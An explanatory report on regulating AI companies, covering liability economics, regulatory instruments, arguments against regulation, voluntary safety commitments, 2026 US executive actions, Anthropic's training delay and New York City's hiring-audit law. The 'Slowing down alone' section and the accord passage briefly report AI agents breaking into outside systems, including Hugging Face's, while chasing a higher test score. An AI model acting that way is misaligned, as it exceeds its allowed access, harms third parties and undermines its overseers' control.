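# Public Regulation of AI Companies: Transparency, Fairness, Accountability and Safety Requirements

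## Why governments regulate AI companies and what they can require

Public regulation of artificial intelligence consists of the laws and official decisions that bind the companies building and using AI systems. Some laws require a company to publish how it tests its products. Others let an authority ban a product or refuse a company permission to operate. General law applied to AI companies before any of these laws did, and it still applies. A company that defrauds a customer or injures a passer-by is legally responsible, whatever technology it used. Most of the debate about AI regulation is therefore about whether to add to general law, and what to add.

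A *developer* (a "provider" in European Union law) is a company that builds an AI model or system. A *deployer* is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a bank that scores loan applicants with software it bought. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and statutes often define it by the computing power used to train it. The distinction between developers and deployers matters when drafting laws because they know and control different things. The developer can retrain a model or decide not to release it. The bank knows who applied for a loan and whom it turned down, but the developer usually does not.

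### Why markets may not be enough

The economic case for regulation rests on the ways that market incentives for safety can fail. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) first describes when those incentives work. If buyers know how safe each product is, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse it, and a company that hurts its customers will lose its reputation. The company therefore has reason to spend about as much on safety as its customers think it is worth. Economists generally accept this reasoning for ordinary products. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper, think it fails in many ways for AI.

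One reason governments regulate AI companies is the *externality*, a harm to people other than those whose decision caused it. For example, courts buy software that estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. If the software is biased, it harms the defendant, who is not the customer. Askell and colleagues also mention workers who lose their jobs to automation, and a general loss of trust in what people read online, a harm too diffuse to attribute to any single company.

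*Information asymmetry* is a situation in which one side, here the developer, knows much more than the other about a product's risks. Buyers of a large neural network can't easily inspect it for risks, much as airline passengers cannot inspect the software that flies the plane. Waiting to see which products fail is a poor way to learn about the risks when a failure could be catastrophic. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, which explains the EU's main AI law, gives a version of this argument as the official reason for legislating. People often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision, so they have trouble telling whether it treated them unfairly when they applied for a job or a public benefit. However, developers do not fully understand their own systems either, and a duty to disclose only helps with what somebody already knows. Where nobody knows the risks, the law would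 have to require someone to test for them first.

The usual legal answer to an externality is *liability*, a duty to pay for harm one has caused. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that liability deters too little when the party that causes harm cannot pay for all of it. A person with $30,000 will treat a court judgment of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since either would take everything they have. An electricity company with $100 million in assets is in the same position when it considers building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. It may build a plant it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety. It also has less reason to buy insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses it would never have had to pay.

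A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. An AI company earns an extra $200 million by releasing a model a month early. The early release adds 1 percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost $50 billion, but the company could pay at most $5 billion before it ran out of money.

| | For the firm | For society, the firm included |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing early | $200 million | $200 million |
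| Cost if the accident happens | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected cost (1 per cent of that) | $50 million | $500 million |
| Result | gain of $150 million | loss of $300 million |

The firm may choose not to wait even if nobody there is reckless or wrong about the odds. It gains from going ahead as long as the added risk is below 4 percentage points, while society gains only below 0.4 points. If the firm could pay the full $50 billion, it would face the same $300 million loss as society and would wait without a regulator's order.

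The form of liability has some effect on how much care a firm takes. Under *strict liability* an injurer pays for any accident it causes; under the *negligence* rule it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that negligence gives the stronger incentive, because a careful firm escapes liability. Suppose the risk of the accident is 1 per cent if the firm waits and 2 per cent if it hurries, and courts regard waiting as proper care. Hurrying then adds $50 million to the firm's expected costs under strict liability but $100 million under negligence, because the firm goes from owing nothing to being liable for the whole 2 per cent risk. Even the larger amount is only half of what the firm earns by hurrying.

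Competition can make the problem worse. Suppose two such firms are competing for a market worth $400 million. If they release at the same time, they split the market, but if one releases a month earlier, it takes the whole market. Each firm that hurries also bears the $50 million in expected accident costs from the example above. The table shows each firm's expected payoff in millions of dollars.

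| | Firm B waits | Firm B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A waits** | A 200, B 200 | A 0, B 350 |
| **Firm A hurries** | A 350, B 0 | A 150, B 150 |

A does better by hurrying whether B waits ($350 million against $200 million) or hurries ($150 million against $0). The same is true for B, so both hurry, and each ends up with $150 million instead of the $200 million it would have had if both had waited. People outside the two firms bear $900 million of expected harm that neither firm will pay for. They get nothing in return, because the firms have only divided the same market a month sooner.

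A penalty of more than $150 million for rushing would reverse the choice in every cell, and both firms would end up richer. That is one reason a company might sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. Askell and colleagues cite Microsoft, which called for regulation of facial recognition, arguing that companies otherwise have too little reason to build safeguards. They also argue that drug companies, which gain a great deal from being early, do not compete by cutting safety because regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised the minimum standard.

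As Askell and colleagues note, the race depends on the assumption that coming first is worth a lot. In many industries it is not, because followers copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If the reward for speed is small enough, the payoffs in the table change and companies are no longer trapped in a race. A price war has the same structure as this race but is good for customers, which is why antitrust law stops companies from agreeing to end it. The same law can also hinder agreements about safety. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that developers who share safety information directly with each other risk breaking antitrust law, and so need to share it through a third party.

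The argument from democratic legitimacy would apply even to a company that had no rivals and could pay for all the harm it did, though most of the other arguments would not. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues object that the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people at more and more tasks, tends to concentrate power and decision-making in an engineering elite. Companies may end up deciding how much risk a city should accept from driverless cars, or whether software may reject job applicants whom no person has looked at. The people affected have no vote on a company's board, and compensating them afterwards is not the same as asking them. The argument is about who should decide, not what they should decide, so a legislature could consider the matter and choose to leave companies alone. It is also only as strong as the legislature's claim to speak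 for the public, which opponents of regulation question.

### What the law can require, and how

Most requirements on AI companies have one of four aims. *Transparency* requirements make a company give information to the public, to an authority or to the people its system affects. *Fairness* requirements forbid it from disadvantaging people because of characteristics such as race, sex or disability. *Accountability* requirements make someone answerable when things go wrong, for instance through record-keeping, a right of appeal, or *incident reporting*, which is a duty to tell an authority about specified failures within a set time. *Safety* requirements aim to stop a system from injuring people or helping others injure them.

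These aims are easy to confuse, and a law that achieves one may do nothing for another. For example, a developer can comply fully with a transparency rule by publishing an honest account of its product, even if the product is unsafe.

Legislators have a fairly small set of instruments for imposing any of them.

| Instrument | What the company has to do | Usual weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or file information, such as test results or its *safety framework* (the document saying which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) | Someone has to be able to check the information and act on it |
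| Audit | Have a system examined against a set measure | The measure may miss the harm, and the company may choose and pay the auditor |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps to prevent a named harm | Nobody is sure what counts as reasonable until a regulator or court decides |
| Permit | Get approval before operating, and keep it | The authority needs enough knowledge to judge, and approval takes time |
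| Ban | Stay out of a product or practice altogether | A loose definition catches useful products too |
| Liability | Pay for harm after the event | The harm has already happened, and the company may be unable to pay |

Laws often combine several kinds of requirement. According to the European Commission, the EU's AI Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth ban, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, takes effect in December 2026. The Act classifies some other uses as *high-risk*, meaning that errors can seriously affect safety or rights. These include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Companies may sell high-risk systems if they meet certain conditions.

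Everything in the table except liability can work before anyone gets hurt, and economists have a reasonably settled way to judge when that is an advantage. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors. Liability has the advantage when companies know more about the risk than officials do, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the better-informed party. Rules in advance have the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm, or would probably never be sued for it. The fourth factor is what each system costs to run. For frontier AI the factors conflict, because developers know far more than officials but could not come close to paying for the worst accidents. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concludes that neither instrument is better in general and society usually does best with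 both.

A company that follows every safety regulation set in advance still does not pay for the harm that remains, so it may do more of a risky activity than it should. Compulsory insurance would in principle correct this. In the example of the early release, an insurer who understood the risk would charge the firm about $500 million more for releasing early, and the firm would wait. But Shavell adds that this works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Otherwise, a fully insured company has less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, which could lose its own money. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) also describes a drawback of allowing only companies with large assets to operate: the rule may shut out poorer parties who ought to be allowed in. For example, a firm that could easily pay for $500 million in expected harm would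 be excluded if the rule required $50 billion in assets.

Legislators must also choose whether to write a rule for uses of AI or for models. A rule on uses applies to anyone who uses AI for a given purpose, such as hiring, but does not regulate the underlying model. Ball accepts that such rules have a place but thinks they easily become onerous and miss precautions only a developer can take, such as making a model resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. A rule on models usually applies above some threshold, often of computing power. Ball objects that these thresholds become outdated. A threshold that only frontier models meet today will apply to much smaller firms in a few years. Thresholds can also miss models that are plainly at the frontier. When developers began to get large gains from extra training after a model's main training run, many thresholds written earlier would not have covered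 the resulting models.

Ball would rather regulate the *company*. Such a rule can cover every model the firm builds, including those it uses only internally, as well as its security and research practices. But the rule needs a test for which companies it covers, and a small firm with one dangerous model could fall outside it. Ball's wider proposal is for private bodies, licensed and overseen by government, to certify developers who volunteer, in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. At least for misuse, this gives up liability, one of the two instruments that Shavell would use together, so the scheme's success would depend heavily on how strict the certifiers were.

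### The case against regulation

Most opponents of AI-specific law accept that companies can do harm, but they doubt that legislators and officials will improve on existing law. The Chicago economist George Stigler made the classic case for this doubt in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), writing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He argued that the power to keep out newcomers is often worth more to an industry than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who will share it. He pointed out that the federal board regulating American airlines had not allowed a new trunk airline since the board's creation in 1938. He also cited Texas and Louisiana, which in the early 1930s let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

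People now call this *regulatory capture*, when an industry comes to steer the body or law meant to restrain it, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. A rule may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to each company but a few dollars to each voter, so only the companies try to influence it.

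In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially exposed to industry influence. Officials lack technical staff, so they turn to experts who work for the largest companies, and the companies recommend their own existing practices as the standard. Dickinson's main illustration is California's 2018 consumer privacy law. Legislators passed it in a hurry to head off a stricter ballot measure, and lobbyists concentrated on shaping the bill rather than blocking it, with some success.

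An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, and his own evidence is more mixed than his slogan. When the federal government allocated oil import quotas, the smallest refiners got 11.4 per cent of their daily needs and the largest got 3.8 per cent, because small firms have votes and sympathetic congressmen. Dickinson concedes that the California law gave users meaningful new rights despite the lobbyists' involvement. Capture is also not a reason to prefer inaction, because an industry strong enough to write its own regulation is strong enough to obtain immunity from lawsuits or prevent any law from passing. The argument does justify suspicion of rules that the largest companies could satisfy without changing anything.

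A second objection, which Dickinson takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that the knowledge needed for good rules is too dispersed for a legislature to collect, even if every official is honest. To regulate driverless cars well, lawmakers would need to understand the sensors, how drivers behave in each town, and how much risk each resident will accept for convenience. Dickinson observes that after a century of interest scientists still disagree about whether moderate drinking is bad for people, and asks what chance there is of wise rules for generative AI. The proposed alternative is the *common law*, the general principles of negligence, fraud and contract that judges apply case by case.

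This objection applies most strongly to detailed instructions. It applies much less to disclosure and incident-reporting rules, which take little knowledge to write and produce new knowledge. The common law is also a system of liability after the event, so it runs directly into the difficulty Shavell identified. Dickinson warns against comparing a flawed market with a perfect regulator, and the same warning applies to assuming perfect courts. The case for leaving things to judges is strong when harms are frequent and moderate in size, the victim is identifiable and the company is solvent. It is weak for the $50 billion accident, because the defendant will be bankrupt before the judge can learn anything from the case.

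Regulators also face a problem of timing, which Collingridge (1980) described in *The social control of technology* and which is now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their work and investments around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Some AI rules came too early, including the thresholds that Ball criticises. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes the tension between knowledge and control as deeper than Collingridge did.

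Collingridge thought that trying to predict better was a mistake, but he did not consider control hopeless. He recommended decisions that people can reverse and correct later. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) treats the dilemma as resting on assumptions about timing, knowledge and power that are open to question. For AI, his advice might mean a threshold that an agency can move, a law that expires unless the legislature renews it, or a permit for one district before the whole city. This approach is sensible but has drawbacks. Dickinson describes how American agencies have become so burdened with procedure that they avoid amending rules, and a rule that is easy to revise gives lobbyists a new chance to influence it at every revision.

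The last standard objection is that regulation burdens small companies more than large ones. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because lawyers, documentation and audits cost about the same whatever the company's size. A bill of $10 million a year is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion, and 20 per cent for one that takes in $50 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the views of the economist Sam Peltzman, who finds this effect even in rules that do some good. American drug approval favours established firms over small innovators, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close. A regulation can therefore protect both the public and incumbents, even if the industry has not captured the regulator.

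Legislators usually respond by exempting small companies. This response is fairly convincing for rules about frontier models, which only a few firms build. It is less convincing for other rules, because small companies are the least able to pay for the harm they cause. Liability therefore deters them least, and an exemption also frees them from the rules that apply before harm occurs.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society but think the pace will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They criticise both those who suppose that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and those who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and use regulation to defend them. Their examples of the latter are resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from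 AI. In medicine, they say, people who point out that clinical trials will slow down AI-discovered drugs should also ask whether trials could be faster. They want serious reform of institutions, including regulators, and a broad set of defences centred on *resilience*, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence today.

A society should prepare for failures it cannot prevent, particularly if capable models remain widely available. But the example of the early release suggests that resilience cannot entirely replace rules on developers. Suppose better hospitals, backups and emergency planning cut the cost of the accident from $50 billion to $20 billion. The expected harm falls to $200 million, and society now breaks even on the early release. The public has paid for the hospitals, but the firm's incentive is unchanged because it can still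 lose no more than $5 billion and still gains $150 million by releasing early.

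## Voluntary commitments: what companies did without a legal duty

Since 2023 the largest AI developers have made many promises to be careful, some to governments and some only to the public, though they can usually break them without paying a fine. How well they have kept these promises is the baseline for judging any law on the same subject. Promises are a poor substitute for a law unless companies already do what it would require, in which case the law matters mainly for the firms that hold out.

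### What companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more firms, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

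*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups the eight White House commitments under product safety, security and public trust. For safety, companies promised to have people inside and outside the firm attack their models to find dangerous abilities (*red-teaming*), and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. For security, they promised to protect their *model weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it) and to reward outsiders who report flaws. For public trust, they promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on what models can and cannot do, research risks to society such as discrimination, and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change.

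The text was only three pages long, and parts of it were too vague to violate, such as the passage in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The July version also applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it did not cover a new model that only matched the industry leader's. In September the White House changed the wording to cover any model more powerful than the signatory's own best.

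The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which sixteen companies signed around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more definite. The signatories included Zhipu AI from China and Mistral from France. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it which levels of risk it considered intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those levels. But each company set its own thresholds and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them.

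### How companies scored

Wang and colleagues divided the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence in what the sixteen signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

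The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73). Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for those that signed in September.

Some of the highest marks took little effort to earn. All sixteen companies published their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92 per cent, but half the companies got those points because they made no such models. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper's results section gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but with eleven zeros and no full marks it cannot be above 21.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public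 information with the government.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish information, and companies have good reason to keep their security measures secret from thieves. The scoring was lenient elsewhere. Meta got its point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

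The main limitation is that nobody knows what these companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories did well because their business practices already matched the commitments. If so, OpenAI's 83 per cent reflects those existing practices more than the effect of the commitments.

For the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored developers of general AI models three times on 100 questions about disclosure, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their models after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score has fallen almost back to its first-round level.

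| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score | How the researchers got their information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Collected public information themselves |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Asked companies to submit reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | Used reports from seven companies and collected information on the other six |

The fall is partly due to changes in the 2025 edition, which revised the questions and added companies that disclose little. One of them, xAI, shared last place with Midjourney at 14. But most of the companies that had also taken part in 2024 scored lower too: Amazon by 2 points, Anthropic by 5, Google by 6, OpenAI by 14, Meta by 29 and Mistral by 37. Some companies stopped publishing information they had published before, which the revised questions cannot explain. AI21 Labs, one of the better scorers, gave figures for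 the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

The top three scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may be better able than consumers to insist on information, which would fit the economists' view that markets reward safety when buyers can see it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from a high one. They do not expect market forces to bring much more openness in many of the areas where disclosure is weakest, including training data, computing power and how people use the models.

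### Government testing by invitation

Under the 2023 commitments, the government depended largely on what companies chose to tell it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 let it examine models itself, but only with the developer's consent. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, describes the order as a break with a hands-off approach and traces an earlier draft partly to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release to the public. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours before, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The June order was a scaled-back version.

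Two law firms' summaries, Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) and McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, set out how the process should work:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have 60 days to devise a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
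2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before release. It may also decline.
3. The government asks the developer to help choose trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer releases the model. The order gives officials no power to stop it.

The order also rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for AI models. If the test showed that a model could break into hospital networks, officials could ask the developer to wait, but the order gives them no power to make the developer do so. Because the test concerns cyber capabilities, the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

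If a developer takes part and waits 30 days but its rival does not, the developer gives up the same one-month head start that made both firms hurry in the earlier race example. It may still cooperate, for instance because it sells to the government or wants help judging a model that worries its own staff.

Lawyers took the order seriously even though its terms are voluntary. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period, and said the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. Ropes & Gray (2026) also stressed the institutions that the order builds. This seems right, because an agency that has spent a year testing frontier models will be much better able to write a binding rule than one that has never had access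 to a model before release.

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. One argument for keeping the test classified is that publishing it could show attackers what to look for. But as long as the framework is also secret, outsiders cannot score companies' compliance with it as Wang and colleagues did for the 2023 commitments.

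On 29 September the White House obtained a broader promise, the Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's new official name for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The accord calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee these measures. Under the accord, companies should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests.

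Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable. The accord is clearer than the 2023 text about who should check whom, but its auditors report to the company's own board, which does little for public verification. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it but called it only "a start".

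### Slowing down alone

A company that slows down loses more if its rivals carry on. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

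Later that month, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether the company follows its own safety practices. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called on governments to require other frontier companies to give the same access.

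On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the *pretraining* of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Anthropic delayed it by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the model's weights and its *alignment*, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that push the frontier to alignment and other projects. No incident prompted the delay. Six weeks would be half the lead of a company three months ahead, and in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls it very substantial in a race where American developers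 are rarely more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a much smaller effect on the technology. Using its model, the group estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, notes that Anthropic postponed a training run without stopping its research. Methods that researchers work out in December will still be available in January, so they can make up much of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

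Even if the estimate is right, the delay may still have been worthwhile, because Amodei's stated aim was better security and alignment. Anthropic could use six weeks to protect its weights even if the delay did not change the day dangerous capabilities arrived. But the forecast is evidence against treating the delay as a significant slowdown of AI, as readers of an announcement about pacing the frontier might.

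Anthropic will also, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop later ones. Lifland expects more from this measure. In the model, applying it throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to impose an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days on all frontier companies. The gap between the two waits is roughly what one would expect from a company that wants to slow down but fears losing its place if it does so alone.

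Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that investors always react badly to caution.

### How far promises can go

Voluntary measures are quick to adopt. Companies signed the first White House commitments at least two years before binding rules for the most advanced models took effect in California or the EU. Voluntary measures also leave decisions with the people who know the systems best. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different methods, pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk, and follow one approach in several countries. Successful practices can then become law. Companies first wrote safety frameworks voluntarily, and California later made them compulsory for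 the largest developers.

Amodei believes that good practice also spreads through competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but thinks the overall trade-off is bad if Anthropic's own standard is too low, because the company also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI. Amodei partly concedes this, acknowledging that his approach works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field.

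Voluntary commitments work least well when a company has a strong reason to ignore them. OpenAI scored highest on the 2023 commitments, but Basu cites a New York Times report that its executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. Published policies are therefore weak evidence of how a company will treat an inconvenient warning. Wang and colleagues also warn that a public commitment can give the impression of serious action when the company has changed nothing.

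Agreements between companies might remove the fear of being overtaken, but Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. Ball's warning about antitrust law supports this. Voluntary promises also do not constrain a firm that refuses to make them, or that makes them and does little. IBM scored 95 for transparency, for example, while xAI scored 14. One firm's good record does not make up for another's poor one, especially on safety, where one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster.

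Amodei now wants legislation. In passages that Lifland and Mowshowitz quote, he asks for compulsory risk assessments and testing, a government power to block dangerous models, and regulation in addition to liability. Stigler's readers will be suspicious when the head of a leading company asks for regulation, especially if it would require rivals to do what that company already does. Requiring embedded evaluators would do this, since Anthropic already has them, but Amodei's proposed waiting period would make Anthropic itself wait at least four times as long as it has chosen to.

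## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain hiring and promotion software unless an independent auditor has checked within the past year how it treats people of different races and sexes. Employers must publish a summary of the results, but the law lets them keep using software that did badly in the audit.

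Laurie Cumbo sponsored the bill in early 2020, and the city council passed it in 2021. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, delayed its start twice while writing the detailed rules.

### What employers must do

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guide to the law, explains that the law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion. The job must be based at an office in the city, at least part of the time. A tool that only screens out weak applicants can be covered, even if people make the final choice. The law does not cover tools that search CV databases or invite people to apply.

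An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties:

1. It must have the tool audited every year. The auditor may not work for the employer or the software's vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the city does not approve auditors, so companies can choose their own.
2. It must publish a summary on its website, including the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of people whose race or sex was unknown.
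3. It must notify applicants who live in the city 10 business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. A general notice on its website is enough.

Applicants may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer has to provide one only if another law, such as disability law, requires it.

The law places no duties on the developer that sold the software. Wright and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance* that the city has power over employers within its borders but not over software companies based elsewhere. Leaving developers out weakens the audits, because employers and their auditors usually have no direct access to the developer's training data.

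Under the New York City Administrative Code, the penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Every day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### How an employer can decide that it is outside the law

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. The Rules of the City of New York define that phrase narrowly. The employer must rely on the tool's score or ranking alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

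Suppose two employers buy the same hiring software. The first bases 40 per cent of its decision on the software's score, 30 per cent on an interview and 30 per cent on experience, and must have the software audited. The second gives the score and the interview 35 per cent each and experience 30 per cent, and does not need an audit, although the two employers would probably choose many of the same people. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge an employer's view that its tool does not need an audit.

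*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that industry lobbying shaped this definition and helped limit the audits to race and sex, leaving out disability, age and pregnancy. According to the law firm Proskauer, the city's final rules widened the technical description of covered software but kept the narrow test of how much the employer relies on it. This test matters more in practice, because an employer can easily change how it describes the software's role but not how the software works.

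### What the impact ratio measures

The audit's central number is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. In this example, software decides which applicants go on to an interview:

| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 100 | 25% | 1.00 |
| Women | 300 | 54 | 18% | 18 ÷ 25 = 0.72 |

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. If the software scores people instead of selecting them, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

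Under the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible *disparate impact*, which means that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it. The ratio for women in the example is below 0.8, and the software would have had to select six more women to reach that threshold. The ratio alone does not establish whether an employer discriminated illegally. An employer with a ratio below 0.8 may be able to show that the test is relevant to the job, and illegal discrimination is still possible when the ratio is higher.

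Local Law 144 does not mention the four-fifths rule or set any other pass mark. Under this law, an employer could publish the 0.72 impact ratio and keep using the software. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

The ratio is simple to calculate, but it does not measure whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. Software that chose people at random would be useless, yet it would score close to 1.0 in a large sample. A tool that scored 0.72 might be testing for a skill the job requires.

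The ratio also covers only people who applied. If an advertising algorithm shows a vacancy mainly to men, and the few women who apply do as well as the men, the ratio is still 1.0. The city's law does not cover the algorithm, because it acts before anyone has applied.

For scoring tools, the median is often the wrong score at which to compare groups. Suppose half of 400 men and half of 300 women score above it, a ratio of 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 70 people, and 55 of them are men, it has selected 13.75 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women, so the ratio at the employer's cutoff is 0.36.

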